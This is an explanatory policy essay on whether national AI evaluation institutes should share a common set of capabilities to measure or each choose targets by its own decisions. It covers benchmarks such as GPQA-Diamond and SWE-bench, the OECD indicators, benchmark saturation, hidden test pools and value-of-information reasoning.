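# Whether governments should measure a common set of AI capabilities or each measure what its own policy needs

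## The evaluation institutes and the question before them

An AI safety or security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), described such institutes as a source of in-house technical expertise that lets officials evaluate and monitor the newest models.

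Nine countries and the European Union coordinate this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members have agreed on much about how to evaluate a model, but they have no agreed list of what to evaluate it for, and whether they should have one is unsettled. Few people have argued the question directly, so much of the case for each side has to come from the institutes' practice and their writing on related subjects.

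### One test, from target to decision

Suppose a government wants to know how good a new model is at science. "Science" is too vague to test, so the evaluator first picks a measurement target, the capability to be measured (measurement theorists call it the construct). A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, which may differ from what it tends to do in ordinary use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators from the Network (NAAIMES), uses the ability to answer graduate-level science questions as its example of a target.

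The test items, which are the individual questions or tasks, come next. Evaluators often take them from a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is a common choice for graduate-level science. CAISI used it in April 2026 to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and published the results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

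The same questions can produce different scores depending on how the evaluator asks them, so an evaluation also needs a protocol, which is the full procedure, including the items, prompts, model settings, tools and scoring. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any question) and the maximum amount of reasoning. Such choices are part of elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools or settings so that a test shows what a model can do. A model that misreads the instructions or refuses a harmless question will score below its ability. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing the GPQA-Diamond result that DeepSeek had reported.

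DeepSeek V4 scored 90%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91% and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini 87%.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes two ways to read a score like 90%. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator who reports a one-point gap, like the one between DeepSeek V4 and Opus 4.6, should know which kind of difference they are claiming.

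A benchmark may also fail to measure its target, which is a problem of construct validity. When NIST analysed how 22 models did on GPQA-Diamond, how hard the models found a question was only weakly related to the difficulty its writer had assigned. Perhaps people and models find different questions hard, or perhaps the labels were poor. Either way, "graduate-level" is a less precise description of what the score measures than it sounds. External validity, which is whether a result holds outside the test, is a separate problem. A model that answers exam questions well may not be much use to a chemist in a laboratory.

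The last step is the decision. Sometimes a government or developer has fixed a threshold in advance, a level of the measured capability at which it has said it will act. CAISI's published evaluation of DeepSeek V4 contains no such threshold. The policy purpose is easier to see in CAISI's earlier test of DeepSeek models, published in September 2025 as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI did that work in response to America's AI Action Plan, a Trump administration policy that directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded from the results that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". His conclusion rests on a view about dependence on a rival state as well as on the scores, and a government with a different view could use the same kind of evidence to choose which model to buy. In the 2026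 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI judged most comparable, on five of seven benchmarks.

### How the Network came about

The British and American governments announced the first institutes in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit in the UK, TIME reported. Japan, Singapore and the EU's AI Office followed early the next year. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, governments signed a statement of intent on AI safety science, and Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, announced a network of institutes. The Seoul Statement referred to "complementarity and interoperability" but set no specific goals or mechanisms, as CSIS pointed out. It listed the joint development of evaluations only as something that cooperation "may include".

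The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members, unchanged as of July 2026, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Italy and Germany had signed the Seoul Statement and looked like possible members, but the last place went to Kenya. In the Network's *Mission statement* (2024), the members described themselves as technical organisations and promised to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" through a forum that would align its members and build up the science. Alongside the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced findings from a first joint testing exercise and a joint statement on risk.

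A year later, after a meeting in San Diego held alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name and adopted its present one, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK Government's announcement of 9 December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, gave public trust and AI adoption as the reasons for the work. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of UK AISI, said that because companies develop and deploy advanced AI globally, the approach to evaluating it has to be global too.

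American officials describe the Network rather differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents CAISI as the Network's founder. It says CAISI takes part to further technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". The two accounts are compatible, but members who test models for different reasons may well want different things tested.

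### What the members agreed, and what they left open

The Network published its areas of consensus on 13 February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. There are eight:

1. Evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test.
2. They should report their methods, choices and justifications fully enough for others to replicate the results.
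3. They should fit the test conditions to its purpose, which might be to find a model's best performance or its performance in expected use.
4. They should build in quality assurance even when resources are short, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did.
5. They should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation behind it.
6. They should make the headline findings intelligible to people who are not specialists, policymakers among them.
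7. They should strengthen validity, by giving estimates of uncertainty and by designing protocols around realistic use.
8. They should consider how performance and reliability vary across languages and cultures.

NIST called this consensus "preliminary". It had announced its own draft guidance two weeks earlier in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, where it wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

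All eight points concern how to evaluate. An institute that tested only hacking skill could follow all of them, and so could one that tested only medical advice. The point about languages and cultures comes closest to specifying what to measure, but it only adds a dimension to whatever capability an evaluator is already testing. The requirement for a clear objective doesn't specify whose objective it should be.

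The members also listed five questions that they and the AI industry had not settled. One was whether evaluations should start from "risk models", theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. Another was how much evaluators should disclose, since openness about methods could help someone replicate a dangerous capability. Two others were how flexible a template for reports should be and how to test whole AI systems, meaning the applications built on top of models. The remaining question was "What should evaluators prioritise?" UK AISI framed this as deciding which measures should come first when money, people and time are scarce.

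The choice between common and separate measurements is more or less a question of targets, although it is often presented as a budgeting problem. It also depends on risk models. An institute that starts from a particular harm will measure the capabilities that could lead to that harm, while one that starts from public benchmarks will measure whatever those benchmarks contain.

Since then, individual members have published their own answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covers the testing of applications, and Canada's institute addressed disclosure in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED is the Canadian ministry responsible for industry and science). INESIA, the French institute, addressed priorities. It recommends that evaluators first establish which decision the work will inform, for whom,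 and what results would change the next step, according to the summary in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is one member's advice on how to choose priorities, and two institutes could follow it and arrive at quite different lists.

### Six things on which institutes could agree

"Agreeing on evaluation" can mean at least six different things. This division is a reconstruction; the Network has not set it out this way.

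| Object of agreement | What agreement would mean | In the science example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Institutes use the same words in the same sense | "Accuracy" always means generalized accuracy |
| Methods | They follow the same rules for running and reporting tests | Everyone reports model settings and uncertainty |
| Targets | They measure the same capabilities | Everyone measures graduate-level science |
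| Test items | They use the same tasks | Everyone uses GPQA-Diamond |
| Thresholds | They treat the same level as the point for action | Everyone acts at 90% |
| Decisions | They do the same thing at that point | Everyone restricts the model, or everyone buys it |

Agreement at one row does not bring agreement at the next. Evaluators who shared every definition could still run their tests in incompatible ways. The vocabulary itself is still somewhat loose. NAAIMES uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, and notes that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. Nobody seems to be defending a rival vocabulary on principle, though.

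Governments that share evaluation methods must still choose which capabilities to measure, and that choice can change the verdict on a model. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 roughly matched Opus 4.6 on the two natural-science benchmarks, scoring 90% against 91% and 74% against 72%. On a set of difficult computer-security challenges, it scored 32% against 46% for Opus 4.6, though CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the tasks. A government that tested only science would therefore rate the two models about equal and miss the gap in computer security.

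CAISI combined its benchmarks into a single scale with a technique from educational testing. Each model has a capability level θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability p = σ(θ − δ). The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and gives one half when θ equals δ. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and concluded that DeepSeek V4 trailed the frontier by about eight months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, the model matched American models released only about two months earlier. CAISI committed to its suite in advance, which guards against picking benchmarks to suit a conclusion, but five equally weighted domains may still not suit the needs of Kenya or France.

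Governments that agree on which capability to measure can also still choose different test items, and the choice affects the results. CAISI measured software engineering with SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark, and PortBench, a private one it built itself. DeepSeek V4 came 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark (74% against 81%) and 34 points behind on the private one (44% against 78%). Even when evaluators use the same items, their scores can differ if their methods do. NIST acknowledged that CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores on the same tasks, probably because of differences in the system prompt, in the software that lets a model use tools, and in how much text the model may process.

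Governments are even further from agreeing on thresholds and decisions, and there is less pressure on them to do so. CSIS argued in 2024 that shared definitions would create a "common measuring stick" on which each country could choose its own level according to its tolerance for risk, as countries already do for cars and aircraft. Even two governments with the same threshold might respond differently when a model reaches it, one by restricting the model and the other by issuing a warning.

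The members mostly agree on methods, and even CSIS, which advocates common definitions, was content to leave the level of acceptable risk to each country. They disagree mainly about targets. One view is that the institutes should adopt a common set, a list of targets that all of them would measure, so that one country's findings can be useful to the others. The opposing view is that each should practise purpose-specific measurement, choosing its targets and tests by the decisions its own government has to make. The compromise is to share the methods and let each government pick its own targets.

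## The case for a common set of capabilities

If Japan's institute measured how well a new model finds flaws in software, and Canada's measured how well the same model explains chemistry, neither could check the other's finding. If both measured the same capabilities, each could check the other's results, and comparing scores from successive years would show how fast each capability was growing. Rebecca Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she compares today's AI policymaking to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or a shared definition of a car.

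The other practical arguments are mostly inferred from the conditions in which institutes work. Skilled testers are scarce, and a common set would let the institutes divide the work. One could build the hacking tests and another the biology tests, and each would know that the others wanted the results. Developers would benefit too, because they could answer several governments with one set of tests, but only if those governments accepted one another's results. A government that distrusts a foreign test will repeat it, even if it wants to measure the same capabilities.

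Misuse also crosses borders. Someone in one country can use a model built in a second to attack a hospital's computers in a third, so all three governments have an interest in knowing how good that model is at hacking. This argument is strong for hacking and weapons but much weaker for capabilities like giving advice on a country's own tax law. It therefore supports a short common list of dangerous capabilities better than a long list of everything a model can do.

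Most of the UN's 193 member states are not members of the Network, and many have nobody who could test an advanced model. They will have to rely on other countries' results. If ten institutes each measured something different, those states could not easily use the results to compare models.

Some specialists have supported shared tests, with reservations. In December 2024 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation brought together more than 20 researchers and policy specialists. Their summary, which not every participant endorsed in full, said that jointly developed, open sets of tests were a particularly promising form of cooperation and could help put the EU's AI Act into practice. It also said that formal testing standards might be premature, and that letting different approaches develop would inform later standards.

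### Laws that refer to the state of the art

Expert agreement matters more once a law depends on it. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", so someone has to determine what the state of the art is. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that the NeurIPS conference organise researchers to do this.

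Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, wants agreement on which evaluations are valid and reliable, and on what each costs to run. Seeking agreement could also expose gaps, such as the lack of a biosecurity test that experts trust. He says a law could use CyBench, a test of hacking skill, in two ways. It could require safeguards from developers whose AI agents score highly, or it could make developers run the test and report the scores. Either law would be hard to defend if experts doubted that CyBench measured hacking skill.

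Bommasani takes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as his model. Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who reach agreement through repeated discussion, without voting. Where they can't agree, they state their uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities and record dissent. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that depart from their consensus. For NeurIPS, Bommasani suggests trials that would take few resources: a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after the conference.

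Many researchers would object that their field is too divided for this. Bommasani replies that people who disagree about which risks deserve priority can still agree on better ways to measure. The Network's agreement on methods, though not on targets, supports this. He also concedes that the IPCC's search for consensus favours outcomes with numerical estimates and may play down extreme ones. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks, so a list limited to what they agree on might omit the capabilities that some governments most want to watch.

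Bommasani's proposal would supply only part of a common set, because experts could agree on the best test of hacking without agreeing that every government should measure hacking. Also, the duty in the AI Act falls on developers, and an institute in Nairobi or Tokyo doesn't have to follow it.

### The OECD's nine scales

The most developed candidate for a common set, the AI Capability Indicators, comes from outside the Network. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published a trial version in June 2025, with nine scales that compare AI with human abilities. The OECD has tested 15-year-olds for 25 years through its PISA programme, and its *From PISA to AI* describes the long-term goal for the indicators as "a PISA for AI".

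The OECD's indicators took five years to develop, including an earlier search for a single taxonomy of capabilities. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales. Another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024, some judging the whole framework and others the scale in their own field. The OECD chose to compare AI with human abilities because those abilities change little over time, whereas advances in AI can quickly make a framework based only on benchmark scores out of date.

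Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving information with Google Search, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Experts assign the level from whatever evidence exists, including formal tests, competitions and analyses of particular systems. Where there are no good tests, as for social interaction and creativity, they use their own judgement. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings for November 2024:

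| Scale | Level | Leading systems | What they could not yet do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models | Reason robustly or stop inventing facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models and social robots | Combine social memory with a body and good social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules | Solve varied problems described in ordinary language |
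| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system | Match the full range of human creativity |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Evaluate their own knowledge or absorb unfamiliar information well |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | Learn step by step from contact with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | Cope reliably with large changes in lighting and objects |
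| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Work in cluttered, changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery and industrial robots | Carry out multi-step tasks or work with people reliably |

The experts placed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language and rounded up to 3. A level 3 system understands and produces meaning reliably, draws on broad knowledge, reasons well about logic and social situations, handles text, speech and images, works in many languages and adapts through repeated training. The experts found that the models had most of these abilities but still invented facts, reasoned poorly and couldn't learn as they went along.

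Language models could be rated above level 2 because a system needs to show only "most aspects" of a level, consistently and reliably. The OECD's account of its method sets a stricter rule, in which a rating means that AI can reproduce all aspects of the capability up to that level, although an individual system may lack some. Language models would have stayed at level 2 on a strict reading of that rule. Two institutes using the same scale could easily disagree by a level, which is a large difference when every rating in the table is a 2 or a 3.

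The scales have other gaps, many of which the OECD acknowledges. Some compare AI with average people and others with experts. Inventing facts counts as a problem for level 3 on one scale and level 5 on another. The ratings also predate the reasoning models and agents of 2025, which the OECD left for its next edition. It planned a first update for early 2026, and a project notice on a European Commission site lists keeping the indicators current as one of the year's two priorities.

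A bigger problem for an institute that tests models before release is that the ratings describe the best AI of any kind, not individual models. None of the nine scales covers hacking or help with weapons, where the argument from cross-border misuse is strongest.

The OECD built its AI capability indicators to inform policy on work and education, with support from the German labour ministry, and they are useful for that. In a later paper, the OECD compared the ratings with what different occupations require and found that current AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work. Labour ministries in many countries could use that result without running their own tests, which is an argument for a common set. But a security agency would probably have chosen different scales.

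### Linking the institutes with the UN

Finlay's proposal is aimed more directly at the institutes. She published it on 1 July 2026, the day the UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers from different regions and disciplines, released its first assessment. A week later, governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI, where she was due to co-lead the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

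She asked governments in Geneva to connect the separate international reports on AI safety, strengthen the institutes and invest in open science. She argued that linking the institutes' work with the UN panel would create an opportunity "to define what we measure, and how we measure". That would give countries outside the Network a way to influence what is measured. She doesn't say which capabilities should be on the list or how the panel and the institutes would settle a disagreement.

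Her precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that governments founded in 1944 to replace differing national rules for aircraft. She says the common framework helped reduce accident rates dramatically. The example is encouraging, but airlines and governments had an immediate reason to agree, because an international flight takes off under one country's rules and lands under another's. AI models cross borders without anyone's agreement, so governments feel less pressure to settle on common rules.

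### How a shared test wears out

The main objection to a common set is that developers will train their models to do well on it, and the scores will stop meaning much. Tests also become less informative as models improve, even if nobody trains to the test. CAISI calculates the chance that a model solves a task as p = σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. Under this formula, two models one unit apart in capability score 50% and 73% on tasks matched to the weaker model, but about 98% and 99% on tasks four units easier. The easier test can barely detect the same difference in capability.

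Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out a model that covers both problems. A benchmark score s is the sum of a system's true quality q, a systematic bias ξ and some random noise ε divided by the benchmark's validity B:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

As B falls, the noise grows. Validity is itself a sum over the questions, written here with δ for difficulty to match CAISI's formula:

B = Σ ω · φ(δ − c) · (1 − z)

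Here ω is the importance of a question and c is the capability of the best current models. The function φ is largest when a question's difficulty matches that capability. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much developers or models have already been exposed to the question or adapted to its format. A question that is too easy adds little to B, and one that has leaked completely adds nothing. Leaks can also increase the bias ξ, which makes models look better than they are.

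This theoretical model assumes the shape of φ, but the pattern it describes is familiar. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a language benchmark on which AI models passed human performance within 18 months.

A recent case is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems instead of the original 50. The revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The two scores therefore aren't strictly comparable, though errors on that scale can't explain most of the rise. The test could no longer distinguish the best models from better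 ones that followed.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped measuring coding ability with SWE-bench Verified, the public software benchmark that CAISI used on DeepSeek V4 (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed had faulty tests, which rejected correct answers. CAISI was still using the benchmark two months later. Leaked problems could explain why DeepSeek V4 came much closer to GPT-5.5 on this benchmark than on CAISI's private one, but the two contain different tasks, so the scores don't prove it.

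A common set could make this worse, because developers would have more reason to prepare for a test if ten governments based decisions on it. Separate national tests would be harder to train for all at once. On the other hand, Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a useful question rises ever more steeply as models improve, because fewer people can write one. A private producer also captures only part of the value of a good test and so spends too little on it. If they are right, institutes have a strong reason to pool their money and experts.

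### Keeping the target and hiding the questions

Institutes can measure the same capability without using permanent or public questions. They could agree to measure skill in biology, for example, but keep the questions secret and replace them as they leak or become too easy. Esposito and Zhang similarly recommend that benchmarks in general have protected pools of questions, public procedures, independent oversight and public funding. Publishing the procedures would preserve some of the openness that Finlay wants.

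NIST began trying out part of this in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). The programme's road map describes a closed testing environment in which some participants supply a task and private data and learn how leading models perform on the task, while others submit models and learn how theirs compare with the rest (NIST, 2026). NIST runs the tests, keeps the data hidden from developers, and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. It hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests.

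The programme started with three tests, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. They consist of 641 trials of reading measurements from quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices that trap electrons), 10,000 of checking variants in images of human genomes, and 3,000 of recognising public safety emergencies in video frames. NIST plans to add harder tasks as models improve.

The launch results in NIST's *AITE Test Results* cover a single unnamed model. Its average error rate on the genome test was 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.57. If that figure is the plain average of the two kinds of error, as its name suggests, a coin toss would do better, at 0.50, so the hidden test was not too easy for this model. Results from one model aren't enough to tell whether the programme compares models well. It is also too early, a few months after launch, to know whether the questions will stay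 secret.

AITE lets whoever supplies the data choose what to test, and NIST selects among the early offers by how easy they are to add and how useful they would be. It is evidence that a government body can hold test data privately, but not that several governments can agree on what to test.

Some governments may prefer to keep their hidden questions to themselves. Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services, built a 600-question chemistry benchmark with CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell, Scale's policy head, argued that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but each additional institute that holds a secret question creates another chance for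 it to leak.

Replacing the questions also makes it harder to compare scores over time, which was one of the main reasons for a common set. To link an old test to a new one, institutes would have to reuse some old questions or run older models on the new ones. Reused questions may already have leaked, and developers may have withdrawn the older models. Even if the questions stay secret, developers can train for the capability being tested. If they know that institutes test genome images, a model may get better at genome images without becoming much more useful to a biologist. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, although NIST hopes that some generalisation will be possible once there are many more tests.

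Hidden questions are also harder to check. OpenAI could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because it could see them. A country that relied on another institute's secret questions would have to trust that someone competent had looked for similar faults.

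## The case for measuring what each government needs

Governments test AI models to make decisions, such as whether to restrict a model, buy it or warn people about it. The main argument for purpose-specific measurement is that governments face different decisions, so evidence that one needs may be useless to another. INESIA, the French institute, has come closest to making this argument. It brings together the national metrology laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria and PEReN, a state office of experts on digital regulation (LNE, 2025).

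INESIA wrote its advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. It recommends that they first establish which decision is at stake and which results would change the next step. They should then start with light tests, which quickly show whether anything needs a closer look, and be open about the limits of what they find. UK AISI's summary of the advice contains no objection to a common set. The conclusion that each government should choose its own targets is an inference from the advice, though a small one.

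### What a test is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from deciding after a test instead of before it. In an invented example, a government thinks a new model has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous. If the model is dangerous and stays on the market, the harm will cost 100. Restricting the model costs 10 and prevents the harm.

Without a test, the government can leave the model alone, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, or restrict it, at a guaranteed cost of 10. Restricting it costs less, so the government should do that. With a perfect test, it would restrict the model only if it was dangerous, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2. The test is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8.

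Suppose a second government has the same fears about the same model but no power to restrict it, perhaps because the developer is abroad and anyone can download the model. It expects to lose 20 with or without the test, so the test is worth 0 to it, even though the test is perfect and the danger is real.

More generally, if p is the probability of danger, H the harm and c the cost of restriction (with c no larger than H), a perfect test is worth

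V = min(pH, c) − pc

The first term is the cost of the best choice without a test, and the second is the expected cost with one. If restriction costs only 1, the test is worth 0.8, because the government can restrict the model without testing it and lose little. If restriction costs 20, the test is worth 16. The test is most valuable here because restricting and waiting have the same expected cost without it.

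Real tests make mistakes, so INESIA's question about results that would change the next step matters. Suppose a test flags half of all dangerous models and wrongly flags a tenth of harmless ones. When a model passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls only from 0.2 to about 0.12. The first government should restrict any model that is dangerous with probability above 0.1, so it would restrict this one whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing to it. For a third government, restriction costs 25 because its companies already depend on the model. This government would leave the model alone without a test but restrict it after a flag, so the test would lower its expected cost from 20 to 14.5. The test is worth 5.5 to this government and nothing to the first, so which test is best depends on who will use it.

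The example is simplified. No government knows that the probability is 0.2, and the one that can't restrict the model probably has other options. Suppose it could halve the harm by spending 5 on its hospitals' computer defences. A perfect test would then be worth 4 to it, but a narrower test of whether the model can attack the software its hospitals use might be worth more.

The calculation also counts only the gains to one government. If a test costs 30 and ten governments each value it at 8, none of them will pay for it alone, although it is worth 80 to them together. So calculating the value of information also supports sharing a test, as long as the governments want the same one.

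Kevin Wei, a fellow at the American think tank RAND, gave evaluators a rougher version of the rule in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (2025). He said policymakers need to care about the capability being demonstrated and be able to do something about it, for example through export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention. He accepted that this could mean testing a capability that isn't the most worrying one in isolation. That seems a real drawback, since a danger that officials haven't noticed yet may go untested. RAND itself tests more broadly than the rule suggests, running many benchmarks on many models to give policymakers an overview of the field.

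### Starting from officials' work

The most detailed proposal for choosing tests by use concerns foreign ministries. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, complain that much research on evaluation begins with a model and a suspected failing, then looks for tasks that expose it. They would start from the work officials do and break it into tasks small enough to test. They give five examples:

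| Stage of work | Task | What the AI system produces | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Map the actors and their constraints | A map of who wants what and what limits them | Coverage, sources, omissions |
| Analysis | Detect signs of escalation | A risk assessment with links to evidence | Calibration, false alarms, resistance to manipulation |
| Strategy | Generate options | A menu of policies | Trade-offs, legality, options that avoid escalation |
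| Execution | Review draft language | Flagged clauses and obligations | Accurate citation, handling of ambiguity, referral to a person |
| Monitoring | Track compliance with an agreement | An assessment with unresolved issues marked | Sources, consistency over time, handling of conflicting reports |

Each task would have a card that specifies what the system does, what the responsible official does, and how to score the result. The card would list separately what an evaluator can score directly, what experts must judge, and what the test should leave open. Where possible, evaluators would compare officials working alone, the model working alone, and the two working together.

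A general test of "skill at foreign policy" would be hard to design because governments want several things at once, including security, legitimacy, economic advantage and their own political survival. Someone has to decide how much each counts, which Pozniak and Sania call partly a political act. A system scored on the economic results of trade talks can't meaningfully be compared with one scored on whether a ceasefire lasts. The test would also often lack an answer key, because the other side hides what it wants.

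Pozniak and Sania used keywords, language models and manual checks to screen 79,954 records published between 2018 and April 2026. They found only 12 papers, about 0.015% of the records, that evaluated AI on foreign policy. Five dealt with real-world statecraft, and the other seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. A check of 500 records that the keyword search had rejected found no missed papers. The screen covered only titles and abstracts, and governments may have classified tests that outsiders can't count. Even so, a foreign ministry that relied on public benchmarks would find very little that resembled its work.

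This doesn't mean that every foreign ministry should build its own tests. Pozniak and Sania list the lack of common public datasets among the field's problems, and they want shared benchmarks within each family of tasks. The French and Kenyan foreign ministries both have to check whether other states keep their agreements, so as users of AI they may have more in common with each other than with their own countries' health ministries. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026) reports that INESIA plans to supply evaluation tools to at least 16 French regulators that enforce the AI Act. If purposes vary that much within one country, a single national list of capabilities may fit them no better than an international one.

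### Testing the product people will use

Governments also use AI in public services. IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) gives healthcare triage, advice to farmers and social protection as examples. People who use these services deal with a whole system, which includes the model, the documents it can search, the filters on its answers and any tools it can operate.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute argues that a weakness in a model can have quite different consequences once the model is built into a product. A model on its own may invent a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to the accounts may pay the wrong refund. Filters and reference documents can also make a system safer than its model. An official who relies on the model's benchmark scores may therefore overestimate or underestimate the product's risk.

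The institute's method starts by identifying which harms matter in the setting and how likely they are. The evaluator then builds a test environment with the same tools, memory and filters that real users will have, but isolated so that mistakes don't affect live services. The test material should resemble the job. A system that writes medical notes should be tested on its summaries of conversations between clinicians and patients, whereas a general benchmark might use multiple-choice questions about medicine.

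Even the right way to score a tool depends on what its user wants. Suppose 50 applicants for a set of jobs are suitable. One hiring tool shortlists 100 people, including 45 of the suitable ones, so its recall (the share of suitable people it finds) is 90% and its precision (the share of its shortlist that is suitable) is 45%. Another shortlists 20 people, all of them suitable, so its recall is 40% and its precision is 100%. An employer desperate for staff should choose the first tool, and one with little time for interviews should choose the second. These numbers are invented, but the institute also uses hiring to make this point.

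The paper also argues against a universal pass mark. It recommends that evaluators list the failures they won't tolerate, and that developers fix the system until those failures stop appearing in tests. For everything else, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, with people doing the same job, or with similar products.

This is good advice for a government that is buying AI, but it is less useful to one that worries about misuse, because criminals won't limit themselves to a health ministry's chatbot with its filters on. A security agency needs to know the most that a model can do for someone who intends harm, and that depends much less on local services. Tailored tests also make comparison harder, as the Singapore institute admits. It treats public benchmarks as a possible starting point and wants shared reporting standards so that outsiders can interpret results from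 different settings.

### How much testing is enough

Regulators that require developers to run tests also have to decide when to stop requiring more. EU law obliges them to act proportionately, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, sets out what that could mean for evaluations under the AI Act. Nine of its 22 authors work at the EU AI Office, but they wrote in a personal capacity, and the European Commission says in *New paper in Science* (2026) that the paper doesn't commit the Office.

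They turn the legal principle into three steps:

1. A test is suitable if it provides enough information about a particular risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
2. It is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing power and staff time, as well as interference with the developer's business or access to sensitive parts of the model.
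3. It is balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the information. This depends on how risky the model seems and on what the developer can afford.

The regulator would start with a cheap test. A model that clearly fails an easy version of a task is unlikely to manage the real one, so the regulator can stop there. If the model succeeds or the result is unclear, the regulator moves to a harder, more realistic test, and continues until it is confident enough in its estimate of the risk. Mougan and colleagues consider the precautionary principle in EU law a weighty reason to keep testing until the regulator reaches that confidence.

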